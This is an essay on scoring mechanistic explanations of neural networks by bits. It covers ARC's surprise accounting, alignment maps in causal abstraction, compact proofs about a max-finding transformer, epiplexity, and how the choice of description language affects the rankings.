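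Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built such a language by grouping directions into blocks. A message lists the active blocks and then gives a position within each one. They derive the penalty for activating a block from a chosen distribution, in which the block is assumed to be active with probability π, so the penalty is a code length. In bits, it is log₂((1 − π)/π) plus a term for the range of possible positions. The first term is about 6.6 bits if π is 1 in 100 and about 10 bits if π is 1 in 1,000.

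Fel and colleagues' full count of bits includes the active blocks, the positions, the correction and the dictionary. On DINOv3, a vision model, all three of their block methods described activations in fewer bits than ordinary SAEs, usually with blocks of two to four directions. On artificial data made of circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block methods recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each part, while an SAE recovered about 53 percent. They generated those data to fit the block assumption, so the DINOv3 result is better evidence that the language suits a real network.

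### Aligning any algorithm with any network

A dictionary describes activations, but an explanation also has to connect them to the steps of an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a method for testing such connections. Suppose a language model has to name the recipient in a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other. A proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. To test it, researchers run the model on two sentences, take the part of the activations that should hold the variable in one run, copy it into the other run, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

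The variable may not correspond to particular units, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations. They swap some of the resulting coordinates and then reverse the map. Most work uses only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

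- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some setting of every layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network's units can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Their experiments did not need even the last assumption. They trained alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which cannot do the name task, and reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

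On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. In the name task, a map trained on one set of names did poorly on new names. Requiring a map to work on new names would therefore exclude some bad alignments, but a successful alignment is still weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call it necessary but not sufficient. They instead test whether two networks share an interpretation, without stating what it is. But their test measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it also depends on the choice of linear maps.

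In surprise accounting, a natural reply to Sutter and colleagues is to include the alignment map in the explanation and count its bits. For example, the 410-million-weight model has 1,024 activations per layer, and its alignment map has eight layers. If each layer of the map has the usual form for this kind of network, with two small networks that each read half the activations through 64 hidden units, the map has about a million weights. At 8 bits per weight, it takes about 8.4 million bits. Each test of the algorithm has two possible answers, so predicting it removes at most 1 bit of surprise. The map would have to predict more than 8 million tests to save as many bits as it takes to state, so it can't achieve a low total by memorizing a few thousand.

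However, the map takes a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the number of tests grows. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps often worked on new test data when the names were familiar, so with enough tests, a map for a random network could save more bits than it takes.

Whether counting bits favors linear maps over nonlinear ones also depends on the code we use for rotations. A rotation of 1,024 activations has 523,776 free numbers, while a one-layer nonlinear map of the same form has only about 131,000 weights. A better code for the rotation would describe only the subspace that holds the variable, since rotating the coordinates within that subspace changes nothing. If the subspace is a single direction, this takes 1,023 numbers, and the linear map's description becomes far shorter than the nonlinear map's.

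The choice of coordinates matters even more. If we describe activations by their values after the nonlinear map, the map becomes the identity and takes almost no bits to describe, while an ordinary rotation becomes a complicated nonlinear function. Müller used the same kind of relabeling to argue against natural universal machines. Calling the nonlinear map complex therefore assumes that the network's original coordinates are simple.

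Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Voita and Titov proposed minimum description length probes in 2020, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate over how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy was never resolved. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps for the name task but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

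Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the choice explicit. They count the bits for a network's parts and connections separately from the bits for matching the parts to human concepts, and note that replacing linear parts with nonlinear ones can lower the first count while raising the second. To align the two counts, they suggest a distribution that gives higher probability to the kinds of parts a researcher expects to be easy to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. A linear map can then take fewer bits than a nonlinear one, but only because the researcher expected linear maps to be easier to understand.

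## Describing the argument

An explanation also needs an argument that leads from facts about the weights and features to the network's behavior, and it isn't obvious why the argument should take any bits. Surprise accounting treats the network as given, and the weights determine the output on every input. Someone with enough time could therefore find every output by running the network on all its inputs. If computation adds no bits, this explains every behavior of every network with a total surprise of 0 bits.

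A useful score therefore has to limit computation somehow, and the limit is part of the description language.

### Why running the circuit doesn't help

ARC's Boolean circuit has only 256 possible inputs, so running it on all of them is easy. Yet ARC scores the unexplained circuit at 256 bits. This equals the number of cases a brute-force proof would have to check, because each run reveals one output, which has a surprise of 1 bit. Running the circuit on 100 inputs moves 100 bits from the residual surprise to the surprise of the explanation, and the total stays at 256. Once we notice the final OR gate, each output has a surprise of 0.415 bits, whether or not we compute it.

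On this reading, doing the computation adds no surprise, but every result that could have turned out differently does. Rescaling the 10-weight network added none because it couldn't have failed.

Under the rule, a full calculation can be worse than no explanation, as in ARC's example of summing twenty digits. Each digit has a surprise of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so specifying all twenty takes about 66 bits. The sum has an average surprise of a little under 6 bits, so a typical sum is better left unexplained.

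### Proofs about one small transformer

Another way to limit computation is to count its steps, as when measuring the length of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input number contributes to the output. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and copies the number with the most weight, which is usually the largest.

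Every proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any network of this design. The second is a record of that calculation carried out on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues ignore the length of the theorem, which is tiny compared with the weights, and measure the length of the record in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

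The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses a theorem that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers each, it is also right on the original input. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check, and the proof assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers instead of trying every order. The sub-cubic proofs don't check all of these combinations. They assume the worst case for every number well below the largest, and for each path through the network separately.

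The last column below is a rough original calculation. It assumes that the behavior is whether each answer is right, and that the probability of a right answer equals the guaranteed accuracy.

| Proof | Length in FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Residual surprise, millions of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 16.8 |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 8.6 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 1.2 |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | 0 |

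To add FLOPs and bits together, we have to decide how many bits a FLOP is worth. If it is worth more than about 3.9 bits, having no proof gives the lowest total. Between 3.9 and 0.23 bits, the sub-cubic proof does. Below 0.23 bits, the cubic proof does, unless one bit is worth more than about 115 million FLOPs, in which case the brute-force proof does. Neither the network nor the proofs determine the rate, which is a good reason for ARC to count surprising results instead of steps.

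Gross and colleagues measure these proofs by unexplained dimensions as well as FLOPs. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that remain if a proof's assumptions about structure are correct. One sub-cubic variant replaces a matrix in the attention head with a simple approximation and bounds the error. It takes about 2²² FLOPs and guarantees only 67.5 percent, so it is worse than the sub-cubic proof in the table by those measures. But it leaves about 2¹² dimensions unexplained instead of 2¹³, so it relies on more understanding of the network.

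The approximation comes from a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts. Gross and colleagues count the steps needed to check this decomposition, not to find it. This is normal for proofs, whose length doesn't include the work of finding them.

The savings grow quickly with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to a transformer with a ReLU layer, trained on modular addition.

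### Changing the proof system

The length of a proof also depends on the system in which we write it. Gross and colleagues allow any system where checking takes time proportional to the proof's length. This excludes Martin-Löf type theory, where a short proof can take a long computation to check, unless we count the checker's steps instead of the proof's length. Without this condition, some computation would again go uncounted, because the checker would do it.

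A theorem that Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 shows how much the choice of proof system can affect the length of a proof. Take a consistent system S that covers ordinary arithmetic, and a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, S could also refute the sentence by checking that proof, so S would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. S can prove it by ruling out every shorter proof, but any proof in S takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom that S is consistent, the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a short proof. We can replace 10¹⁰⁰ with much larger numbers, and no computable function of the short proof's length bounds the length of the long one.

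This is much worse than changing programming languages, where the invariance theorem limits the change in length to a translation constant. The theorem doesn't limit changes in proof length because it concerns the shortest program that prints a proof. The program "search for the first proof of this sentence" is hardly longer than the sentence. If we ignore computation time, every proof therefore takes about as many bits as its conclusion, so proof length is informative only if we count the proof's symbols or the steps needed to check it.

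In principle, then, one new axiom could shorten a rival's proof enough to reverse a ranking. But Gödel's sentences are about proofs, and they don't show that this happens with claims about a network's accuracy. A claim about finitely many inputs can also be proved by brute force, which limits how much any axiom can shorten its shortest proof.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's 1979 work on proof systems is closer to ARC's case. They studied proofs that a logical formula is TRUE for all inputs, the same claim made about ARC's circuit. In their terms, system P simulates system Q if a fast algorithm turns every proof in Q into a proof of the same formula in P. The translated proof can be longer, but its length is at most a fixed polynomial in the original length, such as the square.

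Some systems can't simulate others. A truth table for a circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, while a proof in textbook logic that a mirrored circuit always outputs TRUE needs only a few lines per gate. A less obvious example is resolution, a simple system that many automatic provers use. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Samuel Buss later found polynomial-length proofs of the principle in textbook systems.

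Even when two systems simulate each other, only large differences in proof length are sure to survive translation. Suppose a translation can square the length of one proof and leave another unchanged. For the largest of four numbers, the cubic proof could grow from 2²⁵ to 2⁵⁰ steps, making it longer than the brute-force proof. For 20 numbers, it could grow from 2²⁹ to 2⁵⁸ steps, still far fewer than the brute-force proof's 2¹⁴⁸. The sub-cubic proof takes 2²⁴ steps for 20 numbers, and squaring that would make it longer than the cubic proof. Longer lists wouldn't prevent this, because both lengths grow only polynomially. Ordinary translations rarely affect two proofs this unequally, but simulation doesn't rule it out.

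### What the estimator gets for free

Heuristic arguments are input to an estimator rather than a proof checker. In ARC's 2024 research update, the estimator outputs the best guess of an observer who has done only the computations the arguments describe. It doesn't search for its own arguments, so anything it does by default adds no bits to the explanation.

The designer of an estimator chooses what it does by default and what an argument must specify. Suppose an estimator treats the 1,000 units in a layer as independent unless an argument specifies which pairs are correlated. There are 499,500 pairs, so marking each one as correlated or not takes 499,500 bits. Another estimator could have a single switch for tracking all the correlations, which takes 1 bit. With the switch on, it does the same work as the first estimator with every pair marked as correlated, and it returns the same estimate.

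The estimator also has to derive consequences. When ARC scores the NOT explanation of its circuit, it counts 15 bits for the pattern of NOTs but none for the correlations of −1/2, −1/4 and −1/8 that follow from it. This applies Hilton's principle that a consequence of facts already counted should add no bits. The principle seems right, since otherwise an explanation would take more bits each time someone spelled out a step.

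Without a limit, however, the principle brings back the original puzzle in a milder form. ARC's circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires that may each carry a NOT, so listing all of them takes 45 bits. Every output follows from this list, so if all consequences are free, the list alone is an explanation with a total surprise of 45 bits, far below the 107 bits of the OR and NOT explanations. The full explanation still has a lower total, at 23 bits, but for a messier circuit the list's total might be lower. The same problem arises with a language model's weights. Listing them takes a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible per token once there is enough text to account for. An estimator therefore needs a limit on how far it follows consequences, and different limits give different scores.

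The surprise also depends on what the estimator concludes from outputs it has already computed. The 256-bit baseline keeps the probability of TRUE at 1/2 even after a hundred TRUEs in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repetition, gives the first TRUE a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The probability of 256 TRUEs in a row is then 1/257, which is a surprise of about 8 bits. An estimator that used this rule would score the circuit at about 8 bits without examining any gates, and that score would rank above the full explanation's.

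ARC wants to exclude this kind of inference. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher describes a "mechanistic" estimator as one that never assumes unseen behavior resembles behavior it has seen. His example is estimating the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If we checked 1,000 of them and found that 520 did, a pollster would estimate 52 percent for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 percent and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, so its estimate for the whole range moves by about 2 parts in 100 million. This estimate is poor if a hidden pattern makes even counts more common, but ARC's view is that somebody should then point out the pattern. The ban makes sense for explanations, which are supposed to give reasons, but it is still a choice, and it raises the circuit's baseline from 8 bits to 256.

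Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, so we can compare it with the proofs. According to ARC, his explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy. By the same rough calculation, an estimate that matched the true accuracy of 99.92 percent would leave about 157,000 bits of residual surprise, compared with 1.2 million for the cubic proof.

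The difference comes from how small errors add up. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof based only on their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention head separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A heuristic estimator doesn't need one, because it treats the errors as unrelated by default. If training had lined the errors up, the estimate would be wrong until someone added bits to the explanation to describe the pattern.

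### Structure for an observer with limited time

Three measures from the theory of computation explicitly limit how much computation an observer can do. The simplest is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a set number of steps. The step limit rules out programs that search through all possible proofs. The measure depends on the limit chosen, and the choice of machine matters more than it does without a limit. An interpreter adds steps as well as bits, so a program that finishes in time on one machine may be too slow on another.

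A string can also have low time-bounded complexity because of a pattern that the observer can't find. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string has low time-bounded complexity because the generator can quickly produce it from the seed. But someone who sees only the string can't recover the seed, and so must treat all million bits as random. ARC similarly thinks the best explanation of a circuit that implements a cryptographic hash function would treat its outputs as random.

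The sophistication of a string measures its structure separately from its randomness. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because "all strings of this length" is a short description of a suitable set. The description of ARC's circuit divides similarly. Of the 45 bits in the full list of gates and NOTs, 23 encode the facts in the full explanation. The other 22 encode the arbitrary choices that distinguish this circuit from the other mirrored circuits, and an explanation can omit them.

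Sophistication still depends on a choice of machine and on how typical the string has to be. It also puts no limit on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many complicated objects then count as simple, because a simple program could produce them given enormous amounts of time. Any given formal system is also unable to prove that a particular string's sophistication is above a certain limit. On typical machines this limit is at most a few thousand bits, which is tiny compared with a modern network.

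Finzi and colleagues combine a time limit with the two-part code. Their programs have to compute the probability of any data set, and draw samples from the same distribution, within T steps. For data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible data sets. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. They prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

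The formula has the same two terms as surprise accounting, but it describes data rather than a given network. Finzi and colleagues also define a version in which the observer starts with a model. In that version, whether the puzzle of free computation returns depends on T. Running one of the four-number transformers on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs. If T allows that much computation, a short program can predict every output by running the network. If T allows only 2³⁰ FLOPs, the observer needs a shortcut, such as the calculation in the cubic proof.

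In one of their experiments, the best description changed with the time limit alone, while the data and the machine stayed the same. They trained transformers to predict a row of cells that changes step by step under rule 54, a simple rule that produces moving patterns that collide. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, while the other worked through the rows in between. With little compute, the direct model gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped, probably because it had learned the rule itself, which is short.

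A time limit also makes the order of an argument matter. The surprise of two facts together normally doesn't depend on their order, but this assumes an observer who can work out every consequence. Suppose an explanation includes two random 300-digit primes and their product. If the primes come first, they take about 2,000 bits and the product adds nothing. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits, and so do the primes, because the observer can't factor a 600-digit number in any reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues found a milder effect with chess games. When the final position came before the moves instead of after them, models with enough compute predicted the games less well but learned more structure from them. An estimator with limited time would therefore need a rule about order, such as using the order with the lowest total.

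Epiplexity still requires a universal machine and a value for T, and in practice further choices. Nobody can search all the programs that run within the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They estimate a trained network's description length in two ways. The easier method, which resembles the prequential code for labels, adds up how far the loss was above its final value during training. The more rigorous method builds an explicit code, in which a student network is trained on data generated by a teacher network, and counts the bits needed to send those data to someone who has the student. The easier method usually gives an estimate several times as large, although the two mostly rank data sets alike. A factor that size in the description length of explanations could easily reverse the ranking of two explanations with similar totals.

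One way to avoid picking a single T is to describe a network at several speeds. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description: the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But running that program means repeating the whole training. The ARC researcher suggests that an estimator may need this short program along with a series of others, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls these ideas half-baked, and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. Anyone scoring such a series would also have to decide which speeds to include and how to count the bits that the programs share.

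## Proposals for choosing the language

Weights, features and arguments can be described in many languages, and no technical fix so far determines which to use without a further choice. Researchers and philosophers have suggested basing that choice on the process that made the network, the explanation itself, the human reader, or nature. Others accept that there is no single right choice.

### The process that made the network

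ARC's test for full understanding already takes into account the process that produced a network, because it compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization. Suppose someone trains 1,000 networks and keeps the one that does best on a set of questions, which is about 10 bits of selection. If that network's lead is due only to luck, leaving it unexplained gives a total surprise of about 10 bits too. Because the two amounts match, the test correctly implies that we should stop looking for an explanation.

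For ARC's Boolean circuit, the bits of optimization nearly match the bits in the full explanation, at 24 and 23. The full list of the circuit's gates and NOTs takes 45 bits, of which Hilton chose 21 at random and his procedure fixed the other 24. The extra bit comes from the two wires into the final OR. Neither has a NOT, but the circuit would work just as well if both did.

For its 10-weight network, ARC instead measured optimization by the share of candidates that would do as well. About 4.9 percent of the circuits in ARC's reference class always output TRUE, so by this measure the circuit took only 4.3 bits of optimization, and the 23-bit explanation is far too long. The right measure depends on how the circuit was found. If Hilton had drawn circuits at random until he found one that always outputs TRUE, he would have needed about 20 draws, and 4.3 bits would be correct. With great luck,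 either procedure could have produced the same circuit.

The test doesn't determine which language to use, because changing the language affects the bit counts for both the explanation and the optimization. If we count bits for the wiring that Hilton copied from the top half to the bottom half, both counts rise by 58.5 bits and still nearly match.

A more direct approach would base the reference class on the distribution of what the process produces, but the class has to leave out the part of the process that the explanation is supposed to account for. Hilton's procedure only makes circuits that always output TRUE, so under the full distribution of what it produces, the circuit's behavior has no surprise and needs no explanation. Likewise, a good training algorithm almost always produces accurate networks, so a trained network's accuracy would not be surprising.

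For a neural network, an obvious default is its state before training, when its weights are drawn at random from an explicitly specified distribution. ARC's 2026 research program uses these random networks as the default and treats whatever training adds as structure that someone has to point out.

### Random networks as the default

The program is built around the matching sampling principle. Sampling means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. In ARC's average-case form, the principle is that for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that architecture.

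*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) establishes a case of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Each weight comes from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, where n is the number of units per layer, a standard choice for initializing a network. The task is to estimate the network's average output on Gaussian inputs.

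Their estimator tracks the distribution of the activations through its cumulants, without running any inputs through the network. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with the averages and the covariances. The later ones are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from one.

1. The estimator starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, it computes the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
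3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, it approximates the function with polynomials and works out the cumulants of the result.
4. It drops most cumulants above a chosen order K, and at the last layer it returns the average.

Dropping the higher cumulants means assuming they are negligible, which is true of typical random weights in a wide network, so the reference class is built into the estimator. Wu and colleagues proved that the method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling when the number of layers is fixed and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. It did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers and K set to 4.

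It also estimated rare events well. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples take, its typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, where sampling is worse than guessing zero.

These results are all for untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used the estimator to train a small network to imitate another, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator's guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. They suggest extending the method by treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part and a random part.

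The following calculation, which is not from the proposal, shows how the starting distribution could determine what counts as structure. Suppose a layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, and its weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.088. Each input and output is assigned a plus or minus sign, and training raises a weight by 0.01 if its two signs agree and lowers it by 0.01 if they differ. No single weight looks unusual, since each has moved by only about a ninth of a standard deviation, but the pattern has a large effect on inputs that line up with it.

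Stating the signs takes 511 bits. Once they are known, the 65,536 weights take about 605 fewer bits to describe, so the pattern is worth stating. If the changes were 0.009, the saving would be only about 490 bits, and the pattern would count as noise. If the starting weights had been twice as spread out, even changes of 0.01 would save only about 151 bits. Here the program that initialized the network determines whether the pattern counts as noise, which would otherwise be a matter of taste.

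### Recording structure during training

Finding such patterns in a finished network may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If training scrambled a network's weights like this, a short explanation could exist that nobody would find. ARC therefore wants to watch training and note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. These notes form a string, called advice, that the estimator reads along with the weights.

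In the version of the principle with advice, the advice can be as long as the network's description, up to a constant factor. The estimator has to match sampling on average over many questions about the network, because the advice could simply contain the answer to a single question.

With a limit this loose, the choice of language matters much less. For a network with a million weights at 16 bits each, the limit is at least 16 million bits, and switching between ordinary programming languages adds a few thousand bits to the advice. But the limit doesn't rank two pieces of advice that are both short enough. ARC removes most of the dependence on language by giving up the exact score and judging the advice by the error of the resulting estimates.

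The main objection to letting the process determine the language is that someone has to describe the process. Training depends on a program, a random seed and usually a large dataset. If all three count as given, the weights follow from them, and nothing about the weights is surprising to an observer with enough time to repeat the training. If they don't count as given, they have to be written in some language. ARC suggests that AlphaZero's advice might start with a short program and a seed, but the program's length depends on the programming language. The difference in length between languages is negligible for a network of AlphaZero's size, but it would be much larger than ARC's 40-bit explanation of its 10-weight network.

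The process also has more than one natural starting point. Someone chose the architecture and the starting distribution after seeing which ones worked on earlier networks, and that selection is optimization too. Taking the random network as the default leaves out this selection, which is reasonable if we want to know what training did, but not if we want to know why the architecture works so well.

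### Explanations that name their own reference class

According to ARC, advice can work by pointing to a distribution where the network is typical, since a set of weights that is very unusual in one distribution may be typical of another. This suggests another proposal, in which each explanation would specify its own reference class and the bits needed to name that class would be counted.

ARC wants to allow something like this. Hilton hoped to permit combinations of several classes, as well as "subjective" ones that don't correspond to any precise distribution.

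ARC's circuit shows how much depends on the name. An explanation could take mirrored circuits as its reference class. Every mirrored circuit that ends in an OR always outputs TRUE, so apart from the name, the explanation takes only 1 bit. There are two ways to count the bits for the name:

- We can count how much the class rules out. Mirrored circuits are one in 2²² of the circuits in ARC's original class, so the name takes 22 bits and the total is 23, as before.
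- We can pick the class from a list. If there are 64 classes on the list, all treated as equally likely, the name takes 6 bits and the total is 7.

With the first method, naming a class is another way of noticing facts, and we still need the original class to measure how much the new one rules out. With the second, someone has to write the list and decide how long each name should be. Both methods still require a choice of language, now for specifying the class.

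An arbitrary choice of code usually does less harm when it affects only the names of the classes. Suppose a critic thinks one of the 64 classes on the list deserves half the probability, with the rest shared equally among the others. That class's name shrinks from 6 bits to 1 and the other names grow to about 7, so the gap between two explanations changes by at most about 6 bits, however large the network. Two codes for individual wires could differ by more than 100,000 bits on a network with a million wires, because the difference is repeated for every wire, while an explanation names its class only once. The proposal therefore handles large networks well, as long as a suitable class is on the list.

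Combining classes is harder. Near one million, about 7.2 percent of numbers are prime. The share is about 18.1 percent among numbers that end in 7, or 2.5 times as high, and about 10.9 percent among numbers that are one more than a multiple of 3, or 1.5 times as high. For a number in both classes, we can multiply the overall share by both factors and estimate 27.1 percent. This is right because a number's last digit is independent of its remainder after dividing by 3.

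The same rule gives the wrong probability for numbers that end in 7 and are odd. Being odd doubles the chance that a number is prime, so the rule gives 36.2 percent. But every number that ends in 7 is odd, so the correct figure is still 18.1 percent. The error understates the surprise of each such prime by 1 bit. An explanation that combines reference classes must also describe how they overlap, which takes more bits.

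For subjective classes, it isn't clear that there are any bits to count. ARC describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computation. It mentions two unproven claims in computer science that seem positively correlated, although reasonable people can disagree about how strongly. If one person gives a fact a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.4, their scores differ by 1 bit, and a dozen such facts could make their scores differ by 12 bits.

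The forthcoming paper that Hilton mentioned was most likely *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (October 2024). According to ARC's summary, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to formalize unpredictable errors as a kind of accuracy, ran into barriers on two estimation problems even with small and simple sets of arguments, and rejected that formalization without settling on another. The paper gives no code for naming reference classes and no rule for combining them, so the proposal remains a sketch.

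### The human interpreter

If an explanation is meant to be understood, the language could come from its readers. Gauderis and colleagues develop this idea in a framework that represents a network as a diagram of boxes connected by wires, together with the functions, such as matrices, that fill the boxes. An interpretation assigns each box a human concept, which must fit what the box computes.

Like surprise accounting, the framework starts from a two-part code, with one term for the explanation and one for correcting its errors. But it doesn't add them up. Since the network is fully known, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it. They then bound the length of the explanation by a sum:

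L = L_rep + L_int

Representation complexity, L_rep, covers the diagram and the contents of every box, and we can compute it once someone chooses a code. Interpretation complexity, L_int, covers matching those contents to concepts the reader already has, so it depends on the reader.

Splitting a network into simpler parts usually reduces the bits needed for representation but may increase the bits needed for interpretation, L_int. Under the parsimony criterion, a new decomposition improves the explanation if and only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. This follows directly from the sum of the two, but applying it requires knowing L_int.

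To avoid measuring L_int, Gauderis and colleagues propose comonotonic coding, which requires that whenever the code assigns one model at least as much probability as another, the first is at least as easy to interpret. Under this condition, shortening the representation never makes it harder to interpret, so every compression that preserves the network's behavior also improves the explanation.

They say the code in their worked example doesn't meet the condition. It uses 8 bits for each number and 16 for each box or wire. The example is a linear classifier that reads 64 features and outputs scores for two animals and two colors. They compare one large box with two ways of splitting it into an animal part and a color part. In only one of these does the color part also read from the animal part. The last row and last column of the table are original to this report.

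| Decomposition | Total at 8 bits per number | Total at 1 bit per number |
|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 2,096 | 304 |
| Three boxes, color part reads from animal part | 1,824 | 368 |
| Three boxes, parts separate | 1,744 | 344 |
| Two boxes, parts separate | 1,136 | 240 |

Separating the two parts shortens the description however many bits each number takes, because it removes both a wire and some numbers. But whether three boxes give a shorter description than one depends on the code. With 1 bit per number, the single box has a shorter description than either three-box version, because the extra boxes and wires add more bits than the three-box versions save by using fewer numbers.

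The two-box version merges the two steps of the animal part into one. The classifier is entirely linear, so the output stays the same, and the description shrinks by 608 bits. The merge also removes four intermediate numbers, which is an improvement if they meant nothing to anyone, but a reader might well prefer the longer version if one of them measured whether the animal has feathers.

We can show that this code isn't comonotonic without asking any readers. It gives the same length to every single-box classifier of this size, so comonotonicity would require all of them to be equally easy to interpret. But a matrix with one nonzero number in each row is plainly easier to read than one full of random numbers. The same argument rules out any code that gives equal lengths to models of unequal difficulty.

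Showing that a code does meet the condition is much harder. We could sort 100 decompositions by the length of their representation and ask people to compare each with the next, which takes 99 comparisons. A single clear reversal would refute the condition. If we found none, we would have confirmed the condition only for those decompositions and readers. We would also have had to collect the difficulty ranking that the code was supposed to replace. A realistic test would measure how often a code's ranking agrees with people's on a sample. We would then trust the code on similar cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

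Gauderis and colleagues allow for this, saying that compression helps more reliably the better a code reflects actual interpretation complexity. They motivate the approach with the weak principle of explanatory optimism, their conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of a suitably intelligent system. Their theorems don't assume it. If it is false for some network, compressing with a comonotonic code won't produce a shorter description that is also easier to understand.

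A language chosen for human readers suits interpretability research in which people write explanations for other people, but it doesn't suit ARC, which expects only a computer to read most of its explanations. The same explanation could also score better over time, because researchers need fewer bits to express a concept once they have learned it.

### Natural properties

Philosophers have encountered the same problem. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined the predicate "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

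In English, "green" is simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" has to mention a date, which takes about 15 bits to pick out from the days of a century. But in a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, the definition of "green" has to mention the date. "Grue" is then simpler by the same 15 bits. Müller's argument about relabeling strings relies on the same symmetry.

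Goodman's problem is about extending a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. ARC's mechanistic estimators avoid one version of it because they never extrapolate from a network's observed outputs to its unobserved ones. They still need a vocabulary for describing the structure in the weights, though, and that vocabulary could contain predicates like "grue".

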